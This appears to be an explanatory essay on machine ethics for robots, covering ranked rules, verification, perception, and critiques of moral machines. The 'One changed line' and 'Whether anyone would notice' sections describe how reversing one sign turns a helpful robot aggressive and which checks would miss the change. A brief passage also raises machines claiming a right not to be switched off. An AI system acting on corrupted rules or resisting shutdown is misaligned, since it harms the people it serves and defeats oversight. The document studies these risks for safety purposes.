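Suppose an attacker asks where someone is hiding. Telling the truth violates the rule that protects life, which has priority 100, while lying violates the rule of truthfulness, which has priority 50. The program therefore selects the lie without needing a special exception for attackers, and its output still records that lying violated a rule. When two actions violate the same number of rules at every priority level, the program reports that its rules don't settle the choice, so that a person can make it. The 2019 program would have selected no action in that case.

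Some properties are "hard", which means that the program ranks any action that violates one below any action that doesn't. In the example settings, non-discrimination is hard and the protection of life isn't. If a robot could get everyone out of a fire only by helping the slower, older residents first, and its software labelled that as discrimination, the program would prefer an option that left someone in danger. The paper offers its ordering only as an illustration, but this problem is a good reason to run the conflict checks described earlier before trusting any such list.

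The rest is a proposal. The program's verdicts could become training examples, or could be used to rank a model's suggestions before it acts. Further rules could cover sequences of events, for example by requiring the robot to help within a set number of steps after it detects a threat to life. Such a rule would be a proactive requirement that a machine could check, which the 2019 verification lacked. But the paper doesn't report training a model or testing a robot. It gives worked examples for the C program but no formal proof, although a proof should be easy to write because the method of comparison is simple.

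The paper acknowledges that verifying the inside of an arbitrary language model is unrealistic with current techniques. Any guarantee also depends on the labels being right, because the C program does not observe the room itself and relies on something else to decide whether a life is in danger.

### From a picture to "a person is in danger"

Much of the rule-based work also applies to trained robots. A robot can use a ranking to choose between a language model's suggestions as easily as between grid squares. The properties proved in 2019 would still hold for that choice, as would a deadline for calling an ambulance. A recorder can store the camera images, the written reasoning, the proposed step and the result of the check. It should also store the exact versions of the model and its constitution, since either may change before an investigation.

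The Bristol programmers had marked the dangerous object in advance and defined "in danger" as a distance from it, and every later step relied on that. Such ready-made facts aren't available in a kitchen, where nobody has marked the dangerous objects. A pan is dangerous if it is hot and a toddler can reach the handle, but it is harmless on the draining board an hour later.

A trained model is the only practical way for a robot to recognise danger across many homes, but nobody can write down the property that the model should satisfy, because "always recognise danger" isn't a statement about pixels. Engineers can measure how often the model is wrong on a set of examples, but the result holds only for situations like those examples. In the RoboColiseum tests, adding noise to the images or partly covering the lens lowered all four models' scores, and both can easily happen in a steamy kitchen.

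It helps to use simpler devices than the model for simpler questions. A distance sensor can detect that something is within half a metre of the arm, and engineers can test it thoroughly. If the safety check gets its facts from the same model that plans the task, one mistake can make both fail. If the model misses a toddler in the scene, the robot could bring the toddler a knife, and the safety check would not stop it because it would also have no record of the toddler. A second camera with a separately trained detector would reduce this risk, although two models trained on similar pictures may make the same mistakes.

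Tests of the harder judgements should vary one fact at a time. ASIMOV has a small hand-made set of this kind, with 59 contexts and images and 159 instructions, in which the right answer depends on the picture. "Place paper under this" may be fine where "place finger under this" isn't, and the model has to identify "this" from the image. A version for rescue could show the same person walking towards the same cooker, with the ring on in one video and off in another, or with an electrician's tool bag in her hand.

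## Where the requirements pull against each other

The ranked rules in the 2019 robot met two requirements. People could read them to see why the robot stepped into someone's path, and there were few enough for the model checker to search. Dennis and Fisher give a general reason, which is that declarative programs, such as BDI agents, tend to be easier both to read and to verify. In a declarative program, the programmer states which conclusions follow from which facts and leaves the order of the steps to the computer.

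The requirements also help each other. A simulation that lets a robot foresee a fall could also help people understand the robot. Charisi and colleagues suggest that users could watch it on a tablet to find out what the robot would do in a given situation, and that investigators could use it to replay the moments before an accident. Verification also makes explanations more reliable. The program by Kasenberg and colleagues relies on the assumption that the robot made the best choice its rules allowed, and a proof of the decision step would justify that assumption.

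Elsewhere, the builder has to give something up.

### How much the decision step should know

To make the rescue robot consider whether the person knows about the danger, a builder could add a line to the ranking with three possible results. This would triple the number of cases for two options, from 108 to 324. For three options, it would multiply the number by 27, to about 8.5 million before ruling out impossible cases. The search without this line already took days.

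The builder can avoid this by keeping the extra detail in the simulation. The simulation could use what the person seems to know to predict where she will walk, and still pass on only a distance. Dennis and Fisher propose a similar division. Separate "evidential reasoners" assess safety, privacy and other concerns, each using a suitable method, and a small "ethical arbiter" chooses based on their reports.

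Keeping the arbiter small enough to verify means more of the robot's mistakes will happen outside what the proof covers. The arbiter also can't use facts it doesn't receive, so if it receives only a distance, it can't distinguish a person who has accepted a risk from one who hasn't noticed it.

Starting with few facts in the decision step seems better, because a builder can add more when incidents show the need. The decision step has too little information if investigators keep finding that the robot chose correctly from the facts it had but would have chosen differently with one more. Engineers are trying to verify too much at once if they keep adding assumptions just to let the verification search finish, and runtime monitors keep reporting that those assumptions are false.

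### Short rules or rules that fit

Three ranked laws are short enough for anyone to read and object to. The rule "never override a refusal" is just as short, but it could leave a confused patient without insulin. Adding exceptions fixes such cases but makes the rules harder to read. In one care-robot study by the Andersons, the robot's principle divides the possible comparisons between two actions into 13 regions, and Dennis and Fisher call that a fairly simple case. Complicated rules also need more computing. Charisi and colleagues explain that the more a formal language can express, the more work it takes to check that statements in it are consistent.

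One compromise is a short ranking that everyone affected can read, with a separate list of exceptions, each next to the case that made it necessary. The builder could then describe ten ordinary situations to the people who approved the rules and ask them to predict what the robot will do. If they often guess wrong, the rules are too complicated for their approval to mean much. If they guess right but dislike what the robot would do, the rules are too simple.

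### Settings the user can change

A care robot should suit the person it lives with, but a proof applies only to the exact program checked. Charisi and colleagues suggest offering a few presets, for instance with more or less privacy. Engineers could verify every preset in advance. Many users will never change the default, so it needs the most thought.

Another approach is to fix only some of the robot's decisions. Charisi and colleagues suggest fixed rules where someone could die, and preferences learned from the owner where only autonomy is at stake. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Poulsen describes a wheelchair that works this way. It normally drives itself, but an impatient user can take over the steering and speed. If the user is about to hit something, the controls lock. Engineers can verify the lock regardless of the user's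 preferences, but some users would happily risk a bump to get through a crowded doorway.

A proof can also stay valid while becoming less useful. The properties proved in 2019 hold for any thresholds, even if a user who finds the robot annoying lowers the danger threshold until the robot hardly ever steps in. Adjustable settings therefore need limits as well as a proof.

Settings the robot learns for itself are riskier. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline 16 hours after releasing it in 2016, because users had trained it to make offensive statements.

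The builder has fixed too much of the ethical layer if users keep switching it off to get ordinary things done, and too little if nobody can say which verified version the robot in a particular flat corresponds to.

### When to stop deliberating

If a person is three metres from a hole and walking towards it at one metre per second, a robot that needs two seconds to get in her way has one second to decide. Dennis and Fisher point out that a system mediating between a patient and a carer has more time than a rescue robot, and that one advising a committee could take minutes.

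Longer deliberation might find a better option, or show that the person doesn't need help. The robot can often get some of this benefit without the delay by starting with an easy, reversible action. It could shout immediately and use the remaining second to decide whether to block her path. This works less well when the first action is dangerous, such as when a shout might startle someone on a ladder.

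The builder should be able to tell from the robot's log whether it deliberates for the right amount of time. If the robot often picks the right option too late for it to work, it deliberates for too long. If it often starts a movement and abandons it a second later, it may be acting on too little information, though the 2014 robot did this because it had no memory of its previous choice.

### Who should be able to read the rules

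Charisi and colleagues imagine a standard "ethics markup language" that regulators could read directly from a robot, and add that it would need protection from hackers. Regulators need permission only to read the rules, which can be granted without permission to change them.

Letting people read a robot's rules also carries some risk. A burglar who knows that a robot stops whatever it is doing to block people walking towards danger could send an accomplice towards the cooker to draw it away from the front door. Charisi and colleagues give the example of children who learn that driverless cars slow down for them and make a game of it. The passengers' annoyance might eventually lead someone to disable the safeguard.

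But the children learn this by watching the cars, so keeping the rules secret wouldn't stop them, and it would keep outsiders from noticing a bad rule. The case for publishing the rules therefore seems strong, but the logs, which contain private data, and the means of changing the software should stay restricted. If people begin staging emergencies, the builder has probably published too much detail or chosen a rule that is too easy to game, but the builder has published too little if only the manufacturer can explain why the robot did something.

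### One changed line

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how little someone would have to change to turn a helpful robot against the person it helps. They imagine a woman playing a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and she bets on which one. Her robot, Walter, has X-ray vision. A helpful Walter points out the right cup and stops her from choosing a wrong one.

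In the laboratory version, a NAO robot played the woman and another played Walter. Two marked spots on the floor served as buttons, which a robot pressed by walking onto them. One button stood for a reward and the other for a penalty. The researchers told the assistant which was which, but the "human" didn't know and set off towards one of them. About once a second, the assistant considered five options:

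- do nothing
- walk to the left button
- walk to the right-hand button
- point to the left button
- point to the right-hand button

For each option, a simulation predicted where both robots would end up. It assumed that the "human" would go wherever the assistant pointed. The program then scored each robot's final position by its distance *d* from the penalty button:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

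With *d* in metres, the score is about 0.08 on the penalty button, 0.5 at 25 cm from it, and almost 1 at a metre. The program calculated one score for the "human", *q*ₕ, and one for the assistant, *q*ₑ. Its next line turned these into an overall score for the option. The assistant carried out the option with the highest overall score, provided the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2.

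The researchers changed only the line that produced the overall score:

| Version | The line | "Human" heads for the reward | "Human" heads for the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | *q* = *q*ₕ | Does nothing | Waves and points to the reward |
| Competitive | *q* = *q*ₑ | Walks to the reward itself | Walks to the reward itself |
| Aggressive | *q* = −*q*ₕ | Points to the penalty | Does nothing |

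The results shown cover three replications of each of the six cases, or 18 runs in total. The aggressive version works because of the minus sign. If the "human" is heading for the reward, doing nothing scores almost −1, while pointing to the penalty scores −0.08, so the robot points to the penalty.

Three replications are probably enough because the result follows from the arithmetic. Any program that picks the highest-scoring option will do the opposite if someone reverses the sign of the scores. The competitive version is a little odd because the formula rewards distance from the penalty button, not arrival at the reward. The robot presumably walks to the reward because that option puts it farthest from the penalty.

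The experiment is weaker evidence of how people would react, because its "human" always followed the assistant's advice. A real gambler would probably stop listening after losing twice. A robot that gave good advice on small bets and bad advice on large ones would be more dangerous, because the good advice would lead people to trust it when they shouldn't.

In the collection by Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield calls the few lines that hold such a robot's ethical rules a "single point of vulnerability". This vulnerability comes from keeping the rules short and separate, which also makes them easy to read and verify.

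### Whether anyone would notice

Careful people do miss reversals like this minus sign, although a careful reading of the changed line would reveal it. Bremner and colleagues printed one of their definitions backwards, and the listing for Dennis's aircraft program has the same kind of error.

A model checker is more dependable. The human-safety property from 2019 forbids the robot from choosing an option when another is better for the person, and both altered robots would violate it. But the 2019 check didn't cover the code that compares two distances, so if an attacker reversed that code, only ordinary testing would catch the change.

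A tester watching the robot can't tell whether it is helpful or aggressive without knowing which button brings the reward. Both kinds of robot stand still when the "human" is heading for the button they would choose, and point to the other button when it isn't.

None of these checks would detect a change made after the robot left the factory. To detect one, the robot would have to compare its software with the verified version, for example each time it started. Vanderelst and Winfield consider one such check, in which the robot authenticates its rules with a secure server and shuts down if authentication fails. They call it feasible but doubt that it would deter a determined designer or hacker. It would also let anyone who blocked the connection switch off a care robot.

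### What governance can add

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering can't prevent the misuse of robots, and that preventing it requires regulation backed by law. They are right about dishonest manufacturers. A company that wants an aggressive robot won't run the checks, or will run them on a different version from the one it sells. Someone outside the company needs the power to demand the software, test it and impose penalties.

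Engineering can do much more against hackers and careless programmers. It also helps regulators, who could hardly enforce a rule against aggressive robots without readable code, a stated property and a reliable log. In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield found no binding code of conduct for robotics, although the law already covered some areas, such as weapons and product liability. The EU's newer record-keeping duties could help investigators trace a malicious change, but they wouldn't prevent one.

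Vanderelst and Winfield also warn that, without such governance, ethical robots will increase the risk of malpractice. Whether the risk increases depends on whether people who build unethical robots need this research. A company that wants a robot to sell things would study customers' preferences anyway, so an ethical layer would add little to what it could do, though a ready-made module that predicts what will hurt someone would add more.

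Winfield seems to have become more cautious. In 2013 he wrote on Robohub that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the hazards. By 2019 he valued them mainly as a scientific way to study moral behaviour and was sceptical about using them in the real world. If they ever became practical, he wanted public consultation first and then stricter regulation than for other robots.

### Safe robots instead of ethical ones

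Some critics would avoid these trade-offs by leaving ethical reasoning out of robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that robots should be safe but not called moral. Nobody thinks a lawnmower with a guard or a lift door with a sensor needs to reason about ethics. If a robot is too unpredictable for some setting, people can keep it out.

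Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a situation that matters morally from having a moral role. For example, Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack, but it has no moral role because a human operator decides what to do. They want a moratorium on selling robots that are claimed to have ethical reasoning skills until someone offers better reasons for building them.

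This is a good objection to the hole experiment, because a fence would protect everyone without any robot. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that safety isn't enough in three kinds of case:

- when harm will happen if the robot does nothing
- when the robot has to weigh one person's safety against another's
- when safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine

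Even then, they would leave the judgement to the machine only where handing it to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

Their reply is most convincing when safety conflicts with another value. A rule to warn anyone who approaches a hole is arguably just a safety feature, even though it stops the robot from allowing harm through inaction. But Fabio Fossa, writing in the collection by Poulsen and colleagues, imagines a robot that is perfectly safe and still does something wrong. It keeps feeding a patient of sound mind, without hurting her, after she has decided to stop eating.

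Leaving ethical reasoning out of a machine doesn't remove the ethical choice. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who has been drinking and needs to drive away from a violent partner, but her car has a breathalyser and won't start. They use the case to show how hard it is to say what a moral machine should do. Formosa and Ryan answer that an ordinary breathalyser has the same problem and can't take her reasons into account. Poulsen, who also defends moral machines, disagrees with them here and would keep ethical decisions out of a breathalyser because either choice could hurt someone.

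Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that people should make such choices in advance and the machine should only apply them. This fairly describes the 2019 robot. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) offers a useful test based on how difficult an ethical problem the machine has to solve for itself. A machine that offers insulin when a patient's blood sugar reaches a set level only applies a rule. Ethical reasoning becomes important when nobody can write a complete rule and the machine may face an open-ended range of morally different situations.

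By that test, the Bristol robot is much closer to the insulin machine than to a human carer, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins could probably accept it if its makers called it a safe robot. Their case for a moratorium is stronger for a language-model planner that judges instructions nobody foresaw. Winfield called the moratorium premature in 2019 because commercial development hadn't started. That objection is weaker now that companies test whether their robots' planners refuse harmful instructions.

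### Objections that depend on moral agency

Some objections apply only to machines that are meant to be moral agents in the way people are. Cave and colleagues warn that building machines with sophisticated moral reasoning might create moral patients, beings whose interests count. People might then owe them a right not to be switched off, or even a right to vote. This is a serious worry about some possible future machines, but there is no reason to think that a program that ranks options by distance has interests.

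Other objections of this kind are that moral judgement requires emotions, and that a machine could reason better than people only if there were moral truths for it to know. The ethical layer needs neither emotions nor moral truths, because people supply its rules and it isn't meant to reason better than they do. Fossa argues that much of the critique applies only to the view that moral machines are essentially the same as human moral agents. He prefers to think of them as tools that carry out tasks within moral limits set by people.

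One worry is that robots will take the blame for what their makers did. The Andersons say that their machines can't be morally responsible and that the blame belongs to the designers and builders. Formosa and Ryan compare a robot's owner to a dog's owner, who can be responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it. Human responsibility still has to be written into law, because people tend to blame robots anyway.

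### Objections that apply to a limited layer

Cave and colleagues list three other risks, and an ethical layer doesn't have to be a moral agent to run them.

The most direct risk is that a robot's ethical layer fails or is corrupted. The dark-side experiments show how easily someone could corrupt it. Mass production also makes ordinary mistakes worse, because a small error that would be tolerable in one driver becomes serious when a manufacturer copies it into every car. Cave and colleagues add that a corrupted machine might also give convincing reasons for what it does.

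Another risk, which Cave and colleagues call value imperialism, is that one group's values spread with the product. A handful of researchers chose the Bristol robot's ranking and thresholds. That is fine in a laboratory, but if the same file were used in a million homes, those researchers would be deciding how much risk people in very different cultures may take. Cave and colleagues also point out that some values may not be comparable, in which case no complete ranking of the options exists. The 2019 program needs a complete ranking, whereas the program in *Formal Raising* can at least report that its rules don't settle a choice. Even then, a person lying on the floor may not be able to wait for someone else to decide.

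The last risk is that people lose the ability or willingness to make moral judgements themselves. Cave and colleagues draw on a known problem with automation, where people get out of practice but still have to take over in the hardest cases. They cite Air France Flight 447, which crashed after its pilots responded badly to a stall. If a robot always decides when to press a patient to take her medicine, nurses may be less able to judge a difficult refusal when the robot hands it back to them.

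Poulsen doubts that relying on robots will erode people's moral skills. He compares the worry to Socrates' complaint that writing would make people forgetful, and thinks people will get enough practice from dealing with each other. That may be true of people in general, but it is less reassuring for nurses on a ward where a robot handles most cases of patients refusing medicine. Formosa and Ryan take the problem more seriously and would limit which moral tasks people hand over, and how often. A hospital could check whether it has handed over too much by asking its nurses why a patient did or didn't get her medicine. It has if they usually answer that the robot decided.

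Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object to the word "moral" because it invites users to believe that the robot cares about them. This objection applies to even the simplest ethical layer if the manufacturer advertises it as moral. It is also the easiest objection to meet, because the manufacturer can instead describe what the robot does, for example that it warns someone who walks towards a hot cooker and stops if she tells it to.
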